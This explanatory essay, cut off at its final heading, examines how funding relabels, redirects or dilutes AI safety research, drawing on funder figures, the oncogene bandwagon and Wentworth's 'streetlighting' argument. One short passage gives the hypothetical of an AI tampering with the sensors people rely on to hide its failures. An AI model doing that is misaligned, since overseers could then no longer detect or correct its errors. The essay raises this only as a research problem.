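# How funding incentives relabel research as AI safety work and shape what the field studies

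## What relabeling and distortion mean, and who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it covers how to make a model pursue what its developers intend (alignment), read its internal workings (interpretability), test it for dangerous abilities, and limit the damage if it misbehaves. The rest deals with people who may misuse models, steal them or govern them badly. Until the mid-2010s, a few small institutes and independent researchers did nearly all of this work. Philanthropic funders expect to put well over a billion dollars into the field in 2026.

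Growth on that scale has several possible explanations. Scientists who hear that money is available for a named field may change what they study, or only what they call it. They may also change nothing, while funders pick the people whose work is easiest to judge. These explanations are harder to tell apart in AI safety than in most fields because there is no agreed definition of what counts as AI safety research.

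In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about alignment helped to develop the method, and it is now a standard step in building commercial chatbots. A paper that improves it may make models safer, more useful to customers, or both. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because such work has for-profit value as well as public benefit. Whether a paper that improves human-feedback training counts as safety research depends on how people sort papers. Those who sort by the author's motive will draw a different boundary from those who sort by subject. Those who sort by effect may class the paper as mostly capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks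 in general, regardless of how it affects safety.

Funders' labels also vary and change. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds what it calls AI resilience. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, lists four areas of this work, and only one is the safety of AI models. The others are engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academics, used to run a programme called AI Safety Science and now runs its safety work under the name Science of Trustworthy AI, which a search for the word "safety" would miss.

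### The terms

Relabeling means giving existing work a new field's name without materially changing its questions or methods. For example, a researcher might spend ten years on image classifiers that fail when someone slightly alters a picture, then start describing the same experiments as AI safety. This need not be dishonest, since the old work may bear on the new field's problems. Redirection is a change in what a researcher works on, made in response to money or opportunity. The same researcher would be redirecting if they dropped the classifiers and studied whether language models deceive their users.

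Dilution occurs when a topic's share of a growing field falls while the absolute effort on it holds steady or rises. Displacement occurs when the absolute effort falls because people or money moved elsewhere. People who complain that a field has abandoned its founding questions often have evidence of dilution but describe it as displacement, even though at least as many people are working on those questions as before.

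The topics at issue here are mostly hard problems, meaning problems that their proponents think must be solved to align AI far more capable than people, and that have no agreed method or measure of progress.

Distortion is a departure from the research mix that would best serve a stated goal, so the word means nothing until someone names the goal. If the goal is fewer harmful answers from this year's chatbots, a field that drops abstract theory for testing has improved its mix. If the goal is to align systems far more capable than people, the same shift might be a serious mistake, or it might still be right if testing turns out to be the quickest way to learn. The judgment also depends on expected timing. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, describes one team that plans for transformative AI within a few years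 and others that hedge across longer periods. A theory programme that needs fifteen years looks like a poor use of money to the first team and a reasonable one to the others, though they all want the same outcome. Goals can also change. According to Zaremba's essay, OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and Zaremba now treats alignment as one part of a larger task. Funding research on teenagers and chatbots is a distortion under the older goal but not under the newer one.

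### An invented example

Suppose the number of papers labelled "AI safety" rises from 100 a year to 300. Of the 200 extra papers, 90 are work the same people were already doing under another name, 50 come from researchers who changed topic, and 60 come from newcomers. Only the last two groups are new effort, so the real gain is 110 papers rather than the reported 200.

Now suppose papers on hard problems rise from 20 to 30 over the same period, and the ten additional papers are all new work. This is dilution, because hard problems' share of the field falls from 20% to 10% even though the effort on them grows by half. If the number of papers had instead fallen from 20 to 15 because some authors left for better-funded topics, it would be displacement.

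The renamed papers also affect how large the dilution appears. Assume that their authors were already publishing 90 such papers a year under the old name, and that none of the 90 concerns a hard problem. There are then three ways to do the count:

| Treatment of the 90 renamed papers | Papers before | Papers after | Growth | Hard problems' share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted only once they carry the label | 100 | 300 | 200% | 20% | 10% |
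| Left out of both years | 100 | 210 | 110% | 20% | 14% |
| Included in both years | 190 | 300 | 58% | 10.5% | 10% |

Under a broad and consistent definition of the field, the share of research on the hard problems has barely fallen. Most of the apparent dilution came from relabeling, because counting the renamed papers as part of the field lowered the share of everything else in it. Under a narrow definition, the share did fall, but by less than the raw labels suggest. Critics who cite a fall from 20% to 10% are mixing the two definitions.

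The relabeling did not necessarily do harm. If donors paid for the 90 papers believing they were funding new research, they got less than they thought. If their grants went only to the other 110, the relabeling's only effect on them was a misleading statistic.

### Who pays

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, has a table of yearly figures for 13 funders for 2025 and 2026. Manifund, a small grant platform, is itself in the table. The compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears twice, as when one funder gives to another that then makes grants.

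| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Funder's own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Funder's target, on a page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Funder's own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Funder's own target |
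| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Organisers' expectation for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 (compiler's estimate) | 40 | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates and extrapolations |

The bulletin gives no grand total, but its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The double counting makes both sums slightly too high.

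Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025 across all the causes it supports, including global health, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The table lists more funders than there are independent donors. Moskovitz is the source of $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is also helping to fund Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, backs both too.

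Coefficient Giving's own totals differ from the bulletin's. It reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (its term for training and recruitment), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Manifund counts a different set of grants, those on the public lists of two Coefficient funds, and its total for 2025 is $409 million. Those lists are incomplete, and a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, was still missing.

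These figures are commitments, which can cover more than one year of research. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, runs over two years, and its $68 million for the data organisation Epoch AI runs over three. Doubling the money also does not double the work. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for talent, so part of the increase goes to paying the same people more.

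Few people decide where all this goes. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient's AI grant teams. A Coefficient recruiting post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, tells applicants that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient has itself conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.)

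The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures in the table. In June 2026 Zaremba announced that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had published no list of them. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much will go to model safety and how much to other work, such as air filters against engineered viruses.

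Governments pay for a good deal of safety research, but the bulletin has no row for them, so a full account would add their programmes to the philanthropic total. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies also contribute. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control and robustness.

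It would also include what AI companies pay their own safety staff, but there are no figures for this. Zaremba calls the companies' investment in model safety substantial but gives no number, and neither does Anthropic when it explains why it does the research in-house. The missing figures could matter more than any error in the table. If companies spend more on safety staff than philanthropists give in grants, a study of grants covers the smaller part of the field, and the part least exposed to commercial demand.

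### Money expected from Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its shareholders have promised to give away much of the proceeds. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three channels for this giving. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged roughly $23 billion in stock, by TechCrunch's estimate, which the company would match with about $53 billion. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. Excluding the founders' pledges, the total was about $144 billion at the 23 November share price.

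None of this money is earmarked for AI safety. Anthropic's examples of uses for its fund are donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes how global health and animal welfare charities are courting the company's employees, many of whom cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But even a small share of the money would change the field, since one per cent of $144 billion is $1.44 billion, more than three quarters of what the bulletin's funders expect to give in 2026.

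Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports this projection and points out that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what those companies are worth. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Transformer also thinks it reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI, which wants AI development halted, will receive little money from AI company employees. If so, the donors would shape the field by choosing which groups to fund, even if no one relabeled or redirected their research.

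Coefficient Giving says it is expanding now partly because a wave of new donors may arrive, and it wants organisations to be large enough to use the money.

### What each kind of evidence can separate

We can use the invented field of 300 papers to test the evidence available for the real one. Someone who counted papers by searching for safety terms would find the rise from 100 to 300, but could not tell the 90 renamed papers from the 110 new ones without reading what the same authors published before the funding arrived.

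Grant records are good evidence about selection because they show which topics a funder chose and when. But they do not show what the applicant would have done without the grant, so relabeling and redirection look the same in them. The topic labels are also not fully reliable. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels in Trace, its database of more than 4,900 safety grants, and that some of the database's fund totals are guesses.

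Hiring and training data come closest to measuring absolute effort, so they are the best way to distinguish dilution from displacement. Combined with career histories, they can also separate the 50 papers by people who switched from the 60 by newcomers. But a job title is weak evidence of whether someone works on a hard problem.

Economists who study other sciences can estimate redirection directly by comparing researchers who had a chance at new money with similar researchers who had none. Their results may not apply to a field where a company can outbid every grant. Histories of earlier funding booms add people's motives and the order of events, which these estimates lack, but historians usually choose a case because something striking happened in it. Following a single area of AI safety closely has similar strengths and limits. It can show how a method spread and who left which work to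 take it up, but only for that area.

Audits of safety benchmarks can help show whether the safety label is accurate. If scores on a so-called safety test rise and fall with a model's general ability, the test is less specific to safety than its name implies. An audit cannot show whether the test's makers chose the name to attract money or because they sincerely believed it was accurate.

Distortion is the hardest charge to test because even complete records of money, people and papers would show only the actual mix of research. A critic must also say which goal the field should serve and which mix would serve it better. The best available evidence on both points is the arguments of AI safety researchers, most of whom have a favourite topic.

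## Doable problems and bandwagons in cancer research

Long before AI safety received funding, sociologists of science were studying how people and money move between questions within a field. Joan Fujimura made one of the closest studies, of American cancer research in the late 1970s and 1980s. Scientists had approached cancer through hormones, viruses, chemicals, radiation and the immune system, and within about ten years many of them had turned to genes. Fujimura asked why scientists with working laboratories and reputations in one line of research would go to the expense of joining another.

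### What makes a problem doable

Her answer starts from her 1987 article *Constructing Doable Problems in Cancer Research*. However much a question matters, scientists have to be able to finish the work, and Fujimura called a problem doable when three levels of organisation fit together. The lowest is the experiment, a set of fairly well-defined tasks such as copying a gene and reading its sequence. Above it is the laboratory, with its staff, equipment, budget and other projects. The widest is what she called the social world, meaning the funders, journals, suppliers and colleagues whose cooperation the work depends on.

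Suppose a biologist wants to know why only some tumours spread to other organs. There may be no experiment that could isolate the cause. If there is one, the laboratory may have nobody who can run it, and training someone would mean stopping a project that is going well. Even if the laboratory is ready, the funder may want results in three years when the animal experiments take six. Any one of these mismatches makes the problem undoable, however important it is.

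Sociologists call removing such mismatches articulation work. It includes writing grant applications, hiring, buying materials, convincing colleagues that the results will be worth having, and narrowing the question until it fits. This work has no natural end. *What makes knowledge translation work in practice?*, which applies Fujimura's concept to a project in Cameroon, Jordan and Nigeria, describes alignment as constant organising and reorganising between the levels.

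A doable problem can be important, and it can demand real skill, as cloning a human gene did in 1980. But a scientist choosing between two important questions has strong reasons to pick the doable one. Falkenberg, Sigl and Fochler (2023), in *From ‘making lists’ to conducting ‘well-rounded’ studies*, add that scientists judge doability partly by how a project would affect their careers. A young researcher may have the money and equipment for a project and still treat it as undoable because it would yield too few papers to win the next job.

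### The package

Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) applies this idea to a whole field. Up to 1986, she interviewed scientists, technicians, students, administrators and the managers of a biotechnology company, observed work in university and commercial laboratories, sat in on tumour biology courses, and read documents ranging from journal articles to equipment catalogues.

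Her explanation centres on what she called a standardized package, a theory joined to methods that other laboratories could adopt with little trial and error. The theory was that cancer starts in proto-oncogenes, which every healthy cell carries. Some change turns one of these genes into an oncogene, which drives the cell towards cancer. Virologists reached this idea by studying viruses that cause tumours in animals. Molecular biologists reached it separately, by moving DNA from tumour cells into other cells to see what it did. By 1983 Robert Weinberg, one of the molecular biologists, was arguing that both groups had found the same class of genes.

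Recombinant DNA methods let scientists cut genes out of one organism and copy them in another. Before that, molecular biologists had worked mainly on bacteria and viruses because they had no good way to handle the DNA of more complex cells. In 1973 they joined DNA from a bacterium to DNA from a higher organism, and by 1977 they could clone genes from higher organisms and sequence them fairly quickly.

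Other laboratories could not use these techniques until someone had made them routine. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for DNA sequencing, tested how hard the method was by giving it to a student who had never tried it. The student sequenced about 1,000 bases in seven months and the rest of the same small DNA molecule in another six. In 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of step-by-step recipes. Companies sold the enzymes by mail order, and from 1981 they also sold machines that made short stretches of DNA automatically. One oncogene laboratory needed a full-time technician to fill requests for its gene probes, which are pieces of DNA that bind to a matching gene. The laboratory eventually handed its stocks to a nonprofit supplier.

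A laboratory that ordered one of the probes received a tool for testing whether a particular gene was involved in cancer, along with a theory for interpreting the result. The package could therefore spread faster than either the theory or the methods alone. A cancer laboratory needed the theory to decide which of a cell's many genes to clone, and the methods to act on that decision.

The theory's proponents also promoted it. In 1983 Michael Bishop, a virologist in San Francisco, published a review that proposed experiments linking oncogenes to evolution, epidemiology, medical genetics and normal growth. Fujimura treats the review as a model of how to recruit researchers, because readers in each of those fields could find a project that suited their laboratory. Some of the claims were very confident. *Cancer Today*, in a chapter based on a talk Bishop gave the same year, says the search for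 a genetic explanation of cancer "apparently has reached its goal". One of Fujimura's respondents described a promotional talk to cell biologists and said that most of them were impressed and could not judge the weaknesses in the data.

### Why each group took it up

In 1964 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the main American funder of cancer research, began a large programme based on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers. The programme cost almost $1 billion, and the cancer-causing genes its scientists found in viruses produced tumours only in laboratory animals and cell cultures. A review committee severely criticised it in 1974, and the institute broke it up in 1980. Tumour virologists who switched to studying the related genes in human cells could keep using much of their expertise and truthfully say that they now worked on human cancer.

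Molecular biologists, by contrast, had powerful new techniques but almost no place in cancer research, which was far better funded than most of biology. The oncogene theory gave them a way into the field.

The NCI had to satisfy Congress. Its director, Vincent DeVita, argued that what scientists had learned about oncogenes justified the virus programme after all, along with the institute's entire cancer budget since 1971. The argument had some merit, since the virus work had led to the oncogene theory. But it also shows that a funder can relabel work it has already paid for. The programme's founders had funded a search for human cancer viruses, and DeVita defended it as an investment in cancer genes.

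Students had more immediate reasons to take up oncogene research. One had been studying cellular immunology when a professor advised a change: "There's the funding, go for it." The student applied for a grant, began working on an oncogene called c-myc, and reasoned that they could always change again later. Another researcher described the work as a sequence of obvious steps (identify the protein, clone its gene, sequence the gene) and said there was always money for sequencing, even if it might not solve cancer. Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen papers a year. A virologist told Fujimura that scientists who warned a funder not to expect progress within five years would not get the grant.

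A senior investigator complained that new assistant professors need a grant to keep their jobs, but must first produce preliminary data on almost no money to win one. So the beginner "doesn't go to the fundamental problems that are very difficult" and instead adds a small piece to a well-studied area. The investigator thought this made the science more superficial than it should be, and blamed the way institutions fund and reward young scientists.

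Established researchers could join the bandwagon without giving up their old questions. One scientist who had spent years studying how radiation turns cultured cells cancerous sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA methods, then used them to test whether radiation works by damaging proto-oncogenes. This was more than relabeling, because the scientist's laboratory changed its methods and hypotheses while keeping its question about radiation.

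Companies joined the bandwagon as a gamble. A research director at Hoffmann-La Roche said a firm interested in oncogene products couldn't stay out of the race. The founder of Oncor, which sold oncogene tests, admitted that nobody had yet shown a clear link between oncogenes and clinical use. Oncor's first customers were basic researchers, so it could earn money from the bandwagon before any patient benefited.

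According to Fujimura, scientists rarely abandon a programme that is going well, and money alone does not make them switch. They move when the opportunity clearly outweighs the drawbacks or when their current work is stuck, and in the early 1980s many of them had both reasons.

### The snowball effect

Each group's decision made the next one easier. The NCI's grants created jobs, the jobs attracted students, the students bought materials, and their purchases gave suppliers a reason to make the materials cheaper and simpler to use. By 1984, in Fujimura's judgment, the process sustained itself through what she called the snowball effect, and people were joining the bandwagon mainly because others had.

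As a bandwagon grows, a scientist's decision to join it becomes weaker evidence that the theory is right. Someone who took up oncogenes in 1978 had probably weighed the evidence for the theory, but someone who did so in 1985 might only have looked at where the jobs were. Counting the scientists who worked on oncogenes in 1985 would therefore overstate how many had examined the theory and found it convincing.

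### How much of the growth was new

The study's best-known numbers come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the parent body of the NCI. In 1983 the NIH listed 54 oncogene projects, which received $5.5 million. In 1987 it listed 648, which received $103.2 million. That is twelve times as many projects and almost nineteen times as much money in four years.

But Fujimura's figures came from a keyword search of the NIH's database, which had no oncogene category until 1983. Some of the 648 projects may have been continuing work that acquired the keyword once it existed. The first year's total also looks too low. By Fujimura's own account, oncogenes were already a hot area with substantial NCI funding by 1982, and the institute had started moving oncogene specialists to its Frederick research centre in 1981.

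NIH spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, a category older than the oncogene one, rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. The creation of the oncogene category can't explain this increase, which is larger than the whole oncogene total for 1987. Relabeling could still account for some of it, if scientists in other areas began to describe their work in genetic terms. The categories are also loose. DeVita told Fujimura that the NCI alone spent $198 million on molecular genetics in 1984, more than the whole NIH recorded under genetic manipulation three years later, and that figure included people "tripping on oncogenes but looking for something else".

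The interviews are better evidence than the totals that the research itself changed. The immunology student switched subjects. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York shifted from immunology to molecular biology under a new head, Paul Marks, who replaced the old leadership with molecular biologists. Relabeling alone would not have required new leaders or retrained staff. Fujimura therefore shows that researchers changed direction, partly because of the prospect of quick results. She doesn't show how much of the $103.2 million this redirection accounts for, because she neither counted the people who switched nor followed a comparison group without access to the money.

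Her evidence that other research lost out is weaker. She cites a 1983 news article in *Nature*, in which DeVita said that the NCI had cut chemotherapy by about 30% over six years. This would be displacement, since the absolute amount fell. But DeVita gave scientific grounds for the cut, saying there were things the institute no longer needed to do. It is also hard to blame oncogene research, because the six years began around 1977, and even in 1983 the NIH's recorded oncogene spending was only $5.5 million. The wider move into molecular biology could have contributed, but Fujimura has no budget figures to distinguish this from DeVita's explanation.

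The NCI's budget rose only from $1.2 billion in 1984 to $1.3 billion in 1987, about enough to keep up with inflation. If molecular biology grew quickly within that budget, something else the NCI funded must have shrunk, though these figures don't show what.

### Whether the science suffered

Fujimura wrote in 1988, too early to know what the oncogene programme would achieve, and her study doesn't try to judge it. The senior investigator's remark about superficial science is one person's opinion. Showing that the bandwagon did harm would require comparing what cancer research found with what it would have found without the bandwagon.

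Later results are a strong defence of the bandwagon. In 1989 Bishop and Harold Varmus won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering that the cancer genes in retroviruses come from normal cells, the subject of Bishop's Nobel lecture, *Retroviruses and Oncogenes II*. An NCI official had defended the shift of resources in 1983 by saying that oncogenes might open up new areas of chemotherapy, and research on them did lead to useful drugs. In 1998 American regulators approved trastuzumab, which targets the protein made by the oncogene HER2 in some breast cancers. In 2001 they approved imatinib, which blocks the protein made by the oncogene BCR-ABL and turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a usually fatal disease into one that most patients can live with for years.

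The drugs are better evidence than the prize that the bandwagon was useful. The prize rewarded a discovery that Bishop and Varmus made in 1976, before most people joined. The drugs depended on a great deal of later work, much of it in the 1980s, to work out which genes were altered in which human tumours and what their proteins did. A lot of this was step-by-step cloning and sequencing, the kind of work that one of Fujimura's respondents had called worthwhile even if it might not solve cancer. Small findings in a well-studied field can turn out to be what a drug developer needs.

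Funders who wanted results within a few years got papers in that time, but patients waited decades for treatments, far longer than the early publicity implied. Researchers found mutated RAS genes in human tumours in 1982, and regulators approved the first drug that directly blocks a mutant RAS protein in 2021. The common cure for all cancers that some proponents had hinted at never arrived.

The bandwagon may also have held back other research, which a list of successes would not show. *Is systems biology a promising approach to resolve controversies in cancer research?* (2012) argues that once mainstream biologists had settled on mutations in single cells as the cause of cancer, they mostly disregarded an older view of it as a disorder of whole tissues. Immunology is a more telling example. Sloan-Kettering moved away from it in the 1980s, and in 2018 James Allison and Tasuku Honjo won a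 Nobel Prize for showing how to treat cancer by removing restraints on the immune system. Perhaps those treatments would have come sooner if immunology had kept its researchers and funding. But they may equally have depended on tools that molecular biologists developed in the meantime, in which case the bandwagon sped them up. On balance, the oncogene bandwagon looks like a good choice for anyone who wanted to understand cancer and treat it within a generation, though a different mix of research might have been better.

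Falkenberg and colleagues found a bandwagon in soil microbial ecology that scientists came to regret. Researchers in the field once had to grow microbes in the laboratory and could culture only a small fraction of them. From the 1990s, new methods let them read DNA straight from the soil, and later sequence whole communities of microbes at once. Interviewees described this as a revolution. Some also recalled reviewers who rejected papers and grant applications for not using the newest sequencing methods, and who dismissed data gathered in other ways as worthless. The result was many studies that identified which microbes were present but gave little information about what they did.

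Nearly all the soil scientists Falkenberg and colleagues spoke to now want broader studies that combine sequencing with experiments on living microbes and measurements of the soil. They find these studies hard to fund and slow to publish because no ready-made package exists for them. Tenured scientists could sometimes ignore the fashion for sequencing, but junior ones felt they could not. These accounts are recollections, shaped by what the interviewees now consider good research, and sequencing did reveal most of the organisms the field studies for the first time. Still, the accounts suggest that even when a bandwagon begins with a real advance, people may keep using a method after they stop believing it answers their most important questions, because their careers and funding have come to depend on it.

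### Umbrella terms

A field can also grow around a name, even if its researchers share no method. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, studied broad labels that tie varied research to a public goal. For example, British research councils planned a £486 million programme on ageing. The label "ageing research" can cover work on frailty, the brain and quality of life, and a minister can see its purpose more easily than that of "biogerontology".

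Such a term takes hold when scientists and funding officials both find it useful. Scientists want money, so they watch the political agenda and adjust their proposals to it, sometimes in content and almost always in wording. Officials want to fund good science that is visibly relevant, so they look for fields they can connect to a public concern. When a funding programme adopts the term, both groups have a reason to keep using it. Institutes rename themselves, as many did for nanotechnology, and new journals and degree courses appear, after which scientists who avoid the label are at a disadvantage.

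Officials can also become attached to a term. Rip and Voß cite research on the "information superhighway", the 1990s phrase for a national computer network. When projects under that name failed, governments blamed particular circumstances and funded more projects instead of reconsidering the promise.

How much of the work under an umbrella term is new will vary. In sustainability research, Rip and Voß describe a "grey zone" between dedicated efforts and existing projects that scientists relabeled only to become eligible for funding. They don't estimate its size. They do argue that a label can change research later even if it changed nothing at first, because funders who have paid for a promise eventually ask for results that match it. On this view relabeling can be an early stage of redirection. And when a term goes out of fashion, some of the institutes, journals and working relationships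 formed under it will remain. (Both scholars had received funding under the labels they were studying, as they acknowledge.)

The word "oncogene" served as a package for scientists and an umbrella term for politicians. DeVita told Fujimura that nobody in Congress understood molecular genetics, but "Oncogenes they know." So he would point at a congressman and explain that both of them carried genes that could cause cancer. The money this raised also paid for genetic research that had little to do with oncogenes.

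Cancer research also shows that a field can keep its name while its work changes. The publisher's summary of Fujimura's later book, *Crafting Science*, describes how cancer went from a set of different diseases marked by uncontrolled growth to a disease of the genes. A count of papers with "cancer" in the title would not have shown this change.

### Signs of a bandwagon

Outsiders can look for several features of these cases in any field, including AI research. These features indicate a bandwagon, but a field could show all of them and still do excellent science.

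- Newcomers can do publishable work within months, using manuals, shared materials and standard tools that somebody else maintains.
- Leading researchers publish lists of open problems that suit those tools. In the strongest cases the lists are addressed to people in neighbouring fields.
- Funders create a category, programme or call for proposals named after the approach. The date matters, because growth recorded just after it may include older work under a new heading.
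- People arrive from other specialities, and their earlier papers show different questions or methods. If only the vocabulary of their papers has changed, relabeling is the likelier explanation.
- Students and supervisors give funding, jobs or speed of publication as reasons for choosing a topic. Late in the process they cite the approach's popularity itself.
- Annual meetings devoted to the approach begin, as they did for oncogenes in 1984, and companies start to sell supplies to the researchers before they have any product for the public.
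- Reviewers ask for the method in papers that could do without it, and colleagues call the alternatives old-fashioned.
- Senior researchers with secure jobs complain about the approach more openly than junior ones, who go on using it.
- Spending or staff numbers fall in another line of research, and the people who left it can be traced to the new one. Without this last sign there may be a bandwagon, but there is no evidence of displacement.

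## The argument that AI safety selects for easy and legible problems

Since late 2024, several AI safety researchers have argued that their field rewards the wrong work. Most of them published on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the field's early debate. Their complaint resembles that of the senior investigator who told Fujimura that young cancer researchers avoid the fundamental problems. The AI safety researchers are harsher because they think the neglected problems will decide whether people survive AI far more capable than themselves.

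### Selection through renewed grants

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, thinks most of the field does what he calls streetlighting, which means working where progress is easy to make or show instead of where the answer is likely to be.

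His main explanation uses two invented graduates. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. He gets some small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and continues, and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work improves humanity's chances.

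Nobody in this story acts in bad faith or relabels their research. Alice is honest about her lack of progress, and her funder would be reasonable to stop supporting her work. The mix of research changes only because of which researchers leave.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly funding can shift a field toward easy problems. Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. In each funding round, a researcher has a 10% chance of a tangible result on a hard problem and a 60% chance on an easy one. If funders renew only those with results, about 5 researchers on hard problems and 30 on easy ones will remain after the first round.

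| | Expected on hard problems | Expected on easy problems | Hard problems' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 18 | 3% |

The 0.5 is an average. There is about a 60% chance that nobody at all remains on the hard problems.

This calculation leaves out the value of the results. Suppose a result on a hard problem is worth *V* times as much as one on an easy problem. The expected value of a researcher's round is then 0.1 × *V* on a hard problem and 0.6 on an easy one, so hard problems are the better use of money only if *V* is above 6. Funders who renew grants based on results end up with the same 18 people whether *V* is 2 or 600, though easy problems are the better use of money in the first case and hard problems in the second. The fall from 50% to 3% therefore doesn't show whether the selection did harm.

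Real funders also recruit. If they keep 100 posts filled and newcomers split evenly between the two kinds of problem, the share of people on hard problems settles at about 31%. But nine in ten of them would be in their first round, so almost nobody would have spent long on the field's hardest questions.

Funders can considerably weaken the selection for easy problems by reviewing less often. If they wait three rounds before they look for a result, the chance of having one rises to 27% on a hard problem and 94% on an easy one. About 14 people then remain on the hard problem and 47 on the easy one, whereas reviewing after every round would have left an average of 0.05 and 11. But less frequent reviews also keep more people who have no useful ideas. The example treats success as luck, and if the 10% who succeed on hard problems are the ones with talent, frequent reviews do some good.

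Wentworth also applies the idea to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) and needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds views that someone could, with effort, read as permitting it. The executive adopts the second adviser's theory, or a version even friendlier to racing. Here the selection works on ideas, so longer grants would not help. The story is not evidence, but even a reviewer who disliked most of the post agreed that companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

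### Flinching away

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. A third invented researcher, Carol, starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people rely on, which would hide its failures and spoil the feedback used to correct it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, but she sees no way to begin and reflexively turns back to something easier.

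In Wentworth's account, Carol finds reasons for working on an easier problem after she has chosen it. She may add an assumption that makes the problem simpler, or argue that solving the easier version is still useful progress. She may say her work is for near-term AI, which will then help solve the harder problems. Most often, though, she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat the work as worthwhile.

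If Carol's reflex is common, patient funding won't fix much. Wentworth would instead recruit people who can see a way into the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, and let them form a community mostly separate from the current field. He blames the field's reliance on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, for bringing in ordinary science undergraduates instead. (One reviewer says he has the facts about trainees' backgrounds wrong.)

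This part of the argument is hard to test. Wentworth writes that people who flinch from hard problems will always find a rationalisation, and will find another if someone argues them out of the first. But a researcher with good reasons for choosing the easier problem would also defend the choice, and might have several reasons. Mathematicians often approach a hard problem by solving a simplified version first. People at AI companies openly defend the strategy of handing later alignment research to AI, and although it may be a bad strategy, they have plainly thought about it.

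One commenter doubted that the flinch happens, since people in this community win respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another said it certainly did, and recalled that five years earlier people had been more honest and would say that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related to AI and safety. If this is accurate, those people knowingly chose topics partly for the money. But it is one person's recollection, and the commenter named nobody.

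### Whether the easy problems are the wrong ones

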